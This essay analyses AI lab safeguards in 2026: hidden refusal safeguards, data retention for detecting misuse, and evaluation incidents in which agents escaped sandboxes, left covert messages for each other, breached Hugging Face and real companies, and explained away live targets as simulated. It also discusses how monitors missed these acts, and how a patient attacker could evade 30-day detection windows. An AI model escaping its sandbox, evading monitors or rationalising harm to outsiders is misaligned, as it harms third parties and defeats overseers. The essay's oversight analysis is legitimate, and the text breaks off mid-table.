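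Anthropic charges for blocked requests in this category to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, but the charge is small. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (the units of text a model processes), 10,000 probes of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100. A well-funded rival could easily afford that, so Anthropic still has to look for suspicious patterns across requests.

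Hiding the safeguard would not have stopped such a rival for long either. Anyone who had read page 13 could give Fable and another strong model the same training problems and look for an unexpected gap in their results. That takes more work than reading a refusal notice, but an AI company is unusually well equipped to do it.

### The case against hiding it

Customers can no longer tell what a bad answer means. Before 9 June, a poor reply about training code meant that the model had failed or the question was unclear. After the disclosure, it might also mean that Anthropic had interfered. Mowshowitz argues that users would suspect interference in far more requests than were affected. He would rather see a visible switch in 0.3% of cases, ten times the hidden rate, than have users worry about 3% of their queries.

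The reaction supports Goldman on this point. He found many people on Twitter confidently claiming that the true rate was much higher than 0.03%. Users could not check the estimate against their own logs, so these people had no good way of knowing, and Anthropic had no easy way to convince them otherwise. The critics Goldman quotes objected to the policy as written. None pointed to a particular answer that Anthropic had weakened, and the design would have made one very hard to identify.

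Researchers also need to know what they are measuring. Understanding AI reports fears that the policy would stop academics from benchmarking the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Because Fable's visible safeguards give notice when they trigger, Anthropic could also report that 20.9% of Fable's trials had triggered a refusal and finished on Opus 4.8, which helps to explain the gap. Inspect, the evaluation software of UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute), can also record the category of a refusal. A hidden safeguard would have lowered the score without producing a refusal that researchers could record.

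The hidden safeguard would also have confused research on misalignment. In the same system card, Anthropic assesses the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers, and from the outside the safeguard could have looked much like that. A developer who caught Fable giving deliberately poor advice on a training run could not have known whether the company or the model was responsible. Lambert put it more bluntly on Interconnects, calling a model that loses intelligence without telling him "categorically misaligned AI".

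The commercial objection is harder to settle. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic let itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. He argued that this would advance the frontier and concentrate power. He also argued that a lab worried about the pace of progress should restrict its own use of the model and leave it open to everyone else.

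Anthropic has given several reasons for the restriction. In the system card, it stressed the danger of speeding up developers whose safeguards are weaker, though it admitted it was unsure how severe that danger was. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its terms forbid using the model to build competing systems, a rule it called standard in the industry, and that it didn't want Claude to help adversaries optimise their chips. Anthropic's help page now lists some work on "certain non-standard chips" among the restricted tasks, which fits the concern about adversaries' chips. In the developer documentation, Anthropic explains the refusal category only by its commercial terms.

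These reasons can all be true at once. Mowshowitz thinks a company may legitimately refuse to help its competitors, whatever mix of safety and self-interest motivates it. But hiding the safeguard also gave Anthropic a commercial advantage. A customer who sees a refusal can take the task to another provider, while one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may keep paying and lose a week. The correction removed that advantage but did not address Howard's complaint. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

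### Hiding how a safeguard works and hiding that it acted

Anthropic also keeps parts of its Frontier Safety Roadmap secret, which is much easier to defend. In a note on the public version, Anthropic says it made the redactions partly to protect sensitive intellectual property and to avoid telling threat actors too much about its current protections. The full text goes to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

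A reader of the roadmap therefore knows that something is missing and roughly why. The redactions also don't change Claude's answers. A bank can use Claude without knowing each classifier's threshold, but it needs to know when a safeguard has replaced or weakened an answer, because its staff may act on that answer.

In June Anthropic published the techniques it might use to weaken Fable but hid each use of them, which was almost the wrong way round. It now shows each refusal and its general category, but not the exact rule behind it. A provider that shows refusals can't hide the rule completely, because an attacker who sees enough of them can work out part of it. The provider can respond by closing the accounts of users who probe repeatedly or by limiting the model to approved customers. Mowshowitz suggests both as alternatives to deception.

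He also objects that every AI company inhibits some answers invisibly, through training. That is true, but training changes the model for everyone, so testers can measure the result, whereas the June safeguard changed it only for requests that Anthropic had singled out. Other practices are less clear-cut. For example, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt when a classifier flags a request. Users can see the limit if those instructions make Claude openly decline part of a task, but the objection to the June safeguard still applies if they make Claude give a worse answer while appearing to try.

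The roadmap's redactions have a weakness too, because outsiders have to trust that the missing passages would help an attacker or a competitor and aren't merely embarrassing. Anthropic doesn't say in the note how much it removed or which goals the redactions affect, and the readers it names all work for the company or help to govern it.

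## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and the argument for it

Anthropic needs some record of requests to look for suspicious patterns across them, but until June 2026 it kept almost none for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it began requiring 30-day storage of all prompts to the two models and all their answers. The rule is still the default, but Anthropic has exempted some customers while it prepares Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system that lets customers hold the records themselves.

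### What the rule changed

Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored traffic from consumers and from businesses without a ZDR agreement. Businesses with such an agreement now had to give up part of it to use the new models. In its own developer console, Anthropic told them to turn on retention for each workspace (a separate area of an account) where they wanted Fable or Mythos, and said their other workspaces would keep ZDR. A bank could therefore use Fable on its own code in a workspace with retention, and an older model on client files in a workspace with ZDR. It would need separate workspaces because Anthropic doesn't offer ZDR in any workspace with access to a covered model, its term for a model under the rule. By November 2026 Anthropic had designated six covered models: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

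Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned businesses that the requirement overrides existing zero-retention agreements and has no opt-out. This is true for traffic to the new models, but customers could still avoid storage by staying on older ones. That option will become less useful over time because Anthropic intends to apply the rule to future models with similar capabilities.

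By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text. An approved reviewer can get access in some cases. The help page gives an automated flag as an example, so there may be other grounds. Each review is recorded in a tamper-proof log, which should deter snooping and would help an investigation after a leak. Customers presumably can't inspect the log unless they are among the "eligible organizations" that can add access transparency logs and customer-managed keys.

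Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days, with two exceptions, one of which it has worded in different ways. In the Hacker News post *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, TomAnthony quoted a help page around the launch that excepted data "part of a safety investigation" and data that the law requires Anthropic to keep. The July text of the retention page instead excepts anything that Anthropic's automated trust and safety systems have flagged. The November page on covered models goes back to excepting data in safety investigations, but describes 30 days as a minimum.

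The difference matters because software can flag content without anyone investigating it, and most flags are false where harm is rare. Read literally, the July wording would let Anthropic keep a lot of innocent text, though Anthropic calls such cases rare. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years.

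### How Anthropic prepared it

Anthropic had been working on retention for months. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap included a goal of writing a comprehensive internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Anthropic sent that report to its leadership on 29 March 2026 and recorded the goal as complete on 2 April. It promised that within six weeks it would either publish a follow-up goal or announce that there would be none.

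On 5 May Anthropic announced there would be none. It said it was already undertaking "a major project to improve our data retention practices" for certain future models, and that other internal processes would advance the work well enough. It also promised to explain its reasoning publicly. The rule took effect five weeks later.

A customer who followed the roadmap closely could have guessed that a change was coming. But "improve" in the entry meant better for safety, and the entry didn't mention that customers would lose zero data retention (ZDR) on the new models. The March report is internal, so outsiders can't see whether it covered letting customers hold the records, an option Anthropic announced in September.

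The idea of analysing traffic after the fact predates the 30-day rule. In October 2024, Anthropic added an outline of future safeguards to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which sets out its safety commitments. One was monitoring that runs separately from the conversation, so it could take longer without slowing the answer. A model that needs little compute would scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Another was a procedure for finding jailbreaks that had already worked and retraining the classifiers against them. Both safeguards are easier to carry out if the provider still has the text of the conversations.

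### The argument in four claims

The case for the rule needs all four of these claims:

1. Some serious misuse is visible only across many requests.
2. Detecting it requires stored prompts and answers.
3. Thirty days of storage is long enough.
4. The provider has to hold the records.

Anthropic argued openly that such misuse exists and that finding it requires stored text. It said much less about the length of the period, and in June it largely assumed that customers could not hold the records themselves. Someone could accept that attackers spread their work over many requests and still think the rule stored too much, for too long, or in the wrong place.

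### Misuse that no single request reveals

OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that some misuse looks harmless one request at a time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might well ask either question and could have good reasons to ask both, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

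An invented example shows how weak signals build up. Suppose the odds that an account belongs to an attacker start at one to a million, and an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as an ordinary user to make each suspicious request. Each such request multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after *n* of them the odds are 1.5ⁿ to a million.

| Suspicious requests | Odds of an attacker | Probability of an attacker |
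|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to a million | 0.00015% |
| 20 | about 1 to 300 | 0.3% |
| 30 | about 1 to 5 | 16% |
| 40 | about 11 to 1 | 92% |

A single request is not enough to identify an attacker, because for every attacker who sends it, about 667,000 ordinary users do the same. After forty such requests from one account, the probability that the user is an attacker is about 92%, with most of the increase coming from the last ten requests. About one in twelve accounts flagged at that point would still be innocent, so reviewing them would make more sense than banning them automatically.

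The calculation assumes that each request is independent evidence, which is often untrue. A bank's security engineer may send forty suspicious requests in an afternoon as part of one authorised test. If the test explains the first request, it explains the others too, so forty requests are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

A standard statistical correction estimates how many independent signals would provide as much evidence as a correlated set. If every pair of requests has a correlation of 0.1, forty requests provide as much evidence as 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.1), or about eight, independent ones. The probability that they came from an attacker then drops from 92% to less than 0.003%. More requests of the same kind would add little evidence, because at that correlation even an unlimited number is equivalent to only ten independent ones.

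Different kinds of evidence, such as a login from an unfamiliar country followed by an unusual interest in copying databases, are therefore more useful to a monitoring system than many similar prompts. The system also has to count ordinary requests, which lower the odds that the user is an attacker. Forty suspicious requests out of 50 are much stronger evidence than 40 out of 50,000. Repetition can still be informative if honest users rarely repeat themselves in that way. For example, few people reword a blocked question 300 times, so doing this is a strong sign that someone is trying to find a jailbreak.

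### The campaigns offered as evidence

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It split its work into small tasks that looked innocent in isolation, a pattern that monitoring across requests should expose. Anthropic said it detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping the operation and closing accounts.

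Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, says that many other groups now work similarly. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007, targeted roughly fifty organisations in fields such as education, energy, healthcare and finance, along with several government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese-speaking operators were probably based in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates. The operators took student records from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' personal details from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

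GTG-10007's research into new software flaws ran for at least a month and continued while the people running it were away, though the threat report gives no total duration for the group's activity. A lead AI agent divided the work among many others running in parallel, so each handled only a fragment. This supports Anthropic's claim that reviewing requests one at a time can miss the larger plan.

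Another detail of the case, however, weakens the argument for retention. The operators saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions and reloaded them when they resumed. A request containing a list of targets and their stolen passwords may look suspicious even if the provider has kept no history, because the attacker has supplied the history. Classifiers that check a whole conversation might have caught some of this as it happened. Anthropic says it identified the operation, banned the accounts and added monitoring, but it doesn't say what first drew its attention or whether stored traffic was necessary.

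The campaigns are also limited evidence for the rule, because the cyber cases all involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover. These cases show that organised groups misuse Claude over long periods, and it is reasonable to expect such groups to want a stronger model. But they can't show how much Anthropic gained by storing the Fable traffic of businesses that previously had ZDR.

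Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 contains an argument that applies more directly to those businesses. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that an intruder can use the account or API key (the secret code that gives software access to a model) of even a trustworthy company, such as a bank, to attack its systems, staff or customers. Anthropic said it had seen such attacks and had caught several only by looking across many requests over time.

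The threat report gives examples of how such thieves use stolen keys. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, switching between keys so that the traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. Checking a customer's identity when it opens an account does not help in a case like this.

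### Whether detection needs the text

In the invented example, the provider doesn't need to keep any of the forty prompts. It could score each request on arrival, update a running total for the account and delete the text. Many signs of a stolen key, such as a change of location or a jump in volume, don't depend on what the prompts say.

In September, Anthropic objected to discarding each interaction immediately. Its objection is a good argument against discarding everything, but it doesn't rule out keeping scores or short labels and discarding the rest.

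Keeping only scores would probably lose too much, though. A reviewer can't tell from a total of forty suspicious requests whether they belong to one authorised test or to five steps of an attack, and the correlation example shows how much that difference matters. If Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak today, it can search last week's prompts for it, but it couldn't do so with only an older classifier's scores. A reviewer also needs to see what a customer wrote to clear an innocent one. At launch Anthropic said it would use the records to find and reduce false positives, as well as to catch attackers.

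The clearest published case of stored text allowing a check that scores could not comes from a failure at Anthropic itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors' exchanges ran without biological classifiers for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the classifiers had also disabled the log of their flags, so there were no scores to review. Anthropic instead ran a newer model over its retained transcripts. Excluding deliberate safety testing, the model flagged 62, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

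That makes a fairly strong case for keeping text somewhere, at least for traffic where a missed attack could be very serious. OpenAI's rival design also supports this case, because it still relies on stored text. In the version Axios describes, the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or with OpenAI under keys the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal.

### Why 30 days

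Anthropic does not explain why the period is 30 days on its retention page or in its September announcement. In the announcement, it says only that detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time". OpenAI also keeps its ordinary abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, so Anthropic may have chosen the number as much from industry habit as from any study of attackers.

The cases in the threat report allow a rough test of the 30-day rule. A 30-day record would cover all three weeks of the ShinyHunters affiliate's use of a stolen key, nearly all of the hacktivist's month-long campaign, and a Russian-speaking criminal's attacks on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. A week of records would have been enough for the attacks on AI companies, but it would probably have missed connections in the two longer campaigns.

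A patient attacker could still try to avoid detection by slowing down. If the forty suspicious requests in the invented example were spread evenly over 80 days, any 30-day window would contain only fifteen of them, and the estimated probability would stay below 0.05%. To counter this, a provider could keep a running score after deleting the text, or keep the records of accounts that already look suspicious. The exception for flagged data partly does the second, but only if something raises a flag within the first month.

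Thirty days would also have been too short to review the contractor failure. If Anthropic had deleted those transcripts after 30 days, it could have checked only roughly the last month of the eleven.

At the other extreme, some attacks finish too quickly for a month of history to help stop them. One of the ShinyHunters breaches went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, and in another the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. For the victims of such attacks, the speed of analysis matters more than the length of storage. Anthropic's roadmap sets a target date of 1 January 2027 for a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement. Until such a system works well, stored records may often help to reconstruct an attack rather than stop it, though this can still protect the next target.

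Thirty days is a plausible compromise between catching slow campaigns and limiting how much sensitive text Anthropic holds. But Anthropic hasn't published evidence that 30 days is the best choice, such as the share of known campaigns it would have missed with 7 days of records or caught with 90.

### Who has to hold the records

The June argument was weakest on who should hold the data. An analyst needs to compare today's prompt with last week's, but last week's prompt can be stored anywhere the monitoring software can read it, including outside the provider's computers.

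Under the June rule, Anthropic did not always hold the records itself. According to its July help page, records from Amazon Bedrock stay in Amazon's cloud and records from Google's platform stay in Google's, though Amazon told customers in its launch announcement, as TomAnthony quotes it, that their data would leave Amazon's security boundary. If storing records with a cloud provider was acceptable for safety, storing them in the customer's own part of that cloud was at least worth considering.

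Central storage has some advantages. The hacktivist who rotated stolen keys left a small part of his campaign in each victim's traffic, so only someone who could compare those accounts would see all of it. An intruder who had broken into a customer's cloud might also find and delete the records there. The customer may even be the attacker, and then it could not be trusted to keep the evidence. Software that scans each customer's store and reports to the provider could reduce these problems, but the provider would then depend on the reports having enough detail to connect activity across accounts.

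Anthropic dropped the custody requirement within three months. When it announced EFS in early September, it still argued for monitoring across time and accounts but let customers choose where to store the data. It also let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR until EFS was ready. This is harder to reconcile with the original argument, because in August Anthropic had called retention essential for detecting and preventing sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

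The exemption is limited to customers who qualify. They may generally use it only for their own internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. These conditions make it less likely that a stranger can misuse the model through the customer's product. They do less to protect against stolen keys, the danger that Anthropic had stressed for large businesses. Anthropic may have decided to accept a few months of weaker detection in exchange for a system that more customers would use. That judgement is defensible, but it treats retention as one safeguard to weigh against others rather than as essential for the strongest models.

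### What customers objected to

Anthropic wrote in its August risk report, which Axios quotes, that the rule would "be unpopular with customers" used to zero retention and could pose real risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. The rule was two months old by then. Five days after the report came out, OpenAI announced that it believed it could serve its most advanced models safely without keeping business customers' data.

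*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses had already declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, keeps some of its questions private so that models can't learn the answers in advance. It wouldn't run its verified tests on Fable because Anthropic would have kept copies of those questions. According to CX Today, Microsoft, which sells access to Claude through its own cloud, restricted its employees' use of the models.

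Regulated businesses had the most specific complaints. Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, cautioned these professions about using Fable for sensitive documents, and the warning still stood when the models returned on 1 July with the rule unchanged. A law firm that has promised clients that its AI supplier keeps nothing would break that promise under the rule, even if the supplier's staff rarely look at the data. The firm would have to ask its clients to accept the retention, and some could refuse.

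Stored text can also leave the provider for reasons unrelated to safety monitoring. In *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said its ZDR customers were unaffected because it had not kept their data. A promise to delete data after 30 days protects customers less than ZDR does, because a court can suspend the deletion. A break-in could also expose up to a month of a customer's work at once, which may include much of the source code of a company that uses a coding agent.

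Customers were also uneasy about Anthropic's discretion to decide what counts as unsafe. Anthropic hasn't published the specific criteria for flagging text, which a person might then read. Publishing them would help attackers avoid detection, but without them, a drug company whose ordinary research resembles what the biology classifiers look for can't easily estimate how often someone outside the company might see its work.

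Anthropic says the companies it consulted generally understood the value of retention, but many, particularly in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required it. The Stack reports that on 20 August, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas described a system that would leave the data on infrastructure the customer owns. Douglas said the company had been working on it with more than 100 customers. Work with that many customers must have begun before OpenAI's announcement, so the announcement probably affected the timing of the news more than the decision to change course.

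### How much misuse retention has caught

Anthropic has published no figure for this. The closest it comes is a mention in its risk report of "several" attacks through compromised accounts or keys, with no count, dates or description of the customers. If Anthropic found those attacks through retained records, the affected customers presumably didn't have ZDR. The attacks therefore suggest what Anthropic might have been missing among customers who did, but they don't show how often it happens.

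The September threat report doesn't supply the missing evidence. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and its only misuse case involving a model of that class concerned distillation. Because of the suspension in June, customers had had access to the two models for only about nine weeks by the end of August. The models' classifiers may have stopped most attackers, others may have preferred models with weaker safeguards, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic credits the models' safeguards with greatly reducing their ability to do harmful cyber tasks, but doesn't single out retention.

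Anthropic does publish figures by detection method for its reports of child sexual abuse material, on its Transparency Hub, a website with half-yearly enforcement statistics. In the first half of 2026, 12,614 reports came from matching files against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. A similar breakdown for cyber misuse could show how many cases a real-time classifier caught, how many were found only through stored traffic, and how many conversations a person read to find them. An attacker would learn very little from such totals about how to avoid detection, and a bank could use them to compare the protection it gets from retention with the risk of handing over its records.

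## The July 2026 incidents and the security reports that followed

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The break-ins happened during the companies' own cybersecurity evaluations, not through misuse by customers. In these evaluations, a model attacks test systems so that the company can learn what an attacker could do with it. Both companies had left off many of the safeguards that come with their products, because otherwise the tests would mostly have measured how well the safeguards worked.

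### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking problems. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage. The AI agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without direct internet access. They escaped through previously unknown flaws in software inside the sandbox, and used the same software to leave each other messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of the behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. There were 198 problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with each other.

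While looking for answers, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that this included five customer datasets. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first disclosure that the agents also entered four accounts on other services. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data. The intrusion didn't even help the agents cheat, because most of them already had the answer and wrongly believed that the grading software would require more.

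Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened, but it had missed earlier chances. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. When agent activity crashed the shared software on 4 July, the security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The people leading that response didn't know how significant the messages were, so the evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online.

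OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chain of thought, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. It later replayed the incident through an expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This result is encouraging but somewhat overstates the monitors' ability, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve how well they detect that kind of behaviour.

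### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for signs of internet access. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, but had reached only two of them when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Neither had noticed anything.

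In each case, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
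- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic described its review as proactive. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticized the company in a letter, pointing out that the earliest of the three incidents had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic's later findings support this criticism. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, the company discovered that its search had missed some runs with internet access, including a fourth incident from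 January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that its behaviour was reckless. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. It also reported in the later assessment that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which it had not mentioned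 in the July post. Both corrections made the incidents look worse, which is a reason to treat a provider's first account as provisional.

Anthropic's claim in July that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour mostly held up. In later tests, Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have stopped all three original incidents, but approved users of Mythos 5 work without those classifiers. A more worrying result is that a newer monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

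### What Anthropic reported on 31 August

In its response, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The UK AI Security Institute had by then reported, on 4 August, a further incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Closing the open connection would not have prevented this incident, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

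Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. For several weeks, it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns from rewards. Most of this work had resumed by 31 August, but some of the riskiest environments were still paused pending a manual review or an updated classifier.

The main new control is a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest agents. It searched recent internal tests and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside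 the sandbox.

Because the July incidents happened in a partner's environment, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Partners should verify that the sandbox is sealed before each evaluation and check that the task can be solved. They should instruct the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access, because a false claim of no access contributed to the July incidents. A monitor should end any run in which the model goes out of bounds.

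Much of the post describes work from before the incidents. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including tasks that rewarded cheating. It also temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented this reassignment as a new response. A customer who read only that article would have thought that Anthropic had just added 150 people to the problem. The reassignment actually came before Anthropic discovered the incidents, and the effort had missed them. Anthropic acknowledges that its spring work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

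It suspects that faulty training tasks were partly to blame. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments known to allow cheating, and in simulations the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. This result makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that such tasks caused the July incidents. In a later assessment, Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

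The post included only a plan to work with METR on outside review. Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR (2026) had already reported in March that one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report on Opus 4.6.

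### Why EFS appeared alongside it

The day after this post, Anthropic announced EFS, under which customers would hold their own records. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026), in the trade publication SecurityWeek, covered the two together, and a reader could easily take EFS for part of the response to the incidents.

EFS came out of the retention dispute, not the July incidents. Work on it was under way before the August post, which doesn't discuss it. EFS applies to customers' traffic, so it would have made no difference in July, when the runs belonged to Anthropic and its partner.

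The two are still related in smaller ways. Anthropic says its security work reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, which matters to any business that still stores its records with the company. Anthropic also found all four incidents by reading old transcripts, one of them from seven months earlier. This is further evidence that reviewing stored text can reveal what live checks missed, but it is weak support for storing customers' text, because transcripts of hacking exercises don't contain confidential information like a law firm's.

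### OpenAI's four layers

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. On 18 November, OpenAI published a more general account of how it controls its models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers: the model's alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. How much OpenAI relies on each layer depends on whether a model is in research, used by OpenAI's staff, or released to the public.

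During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's alignment and depends mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. It trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside restricted sandboxes and virtual machines on an isolated network. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape these environments.

OpenAI loosens the sandbox for internal use, because a model without access to other systems is little help to staff. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes how employees can give the model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, blocking safeguards and real-time monitoring, and watches especially for models that get around restrictions or send sensitive data where it shouldn't go.

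After public release, the model may be working on a customer's own computer, which makes alignment and blocking safeguards even more important. In OpenAI's tests after the July incident, using ChatGPT's production software and system prompt could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Monitoring covers "most" internal and external settings, including all internal ones in which the model uses tools. Chat Completions was an exception at Astra's launch.

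OpenAI had to use the research controls in a real incident before it published this account. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a network misconfiguration. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). In August, OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false positive within 30 minutes. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

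OpenAI has since built a central switch called Control Room, which can stop a research job within 35 seconds. The software that runs a model needs approval from Control Room before it produces output, and if Control Room fails, every request is blocked. This is a better design than relying on each job to shut itself down, as long as nobody can run a model without going through Control Room, which OpenAI says it checks continuously.

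In October, METR reported gaps in the internal monitoring OpenAI used in July. Later that month, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a layered system. According to Business Today, the system now covers all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

### Safety arguments and who reviews them

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind that regulators expect in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case might claim that a model can't reach the internet during training, and cite the network design, the results of attempted escapes and the monitoring records as evidence.

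It isn't clear how strict the requirement is. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still writing the framework for them. By November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. For public release, the firm requirement is the safety review. OpenAI may not have a finished safety argument, of the kind used in aviation, for each model it sells.

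Even a complete argument would depend on evidence that is still weak. Anthropic's pre-release audits, for example, gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the limits of each of its methods, including that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

OpenAI also doesn't specify which of these decisions must be reviewed. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, neither of which is an outside reviewer.

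### Which statements an outsider could check

The table sorts some of the main statements in the two posts, along with OpenAI's September plan for safety arguments.

| Statement | Kind | Who outside the company could check it |
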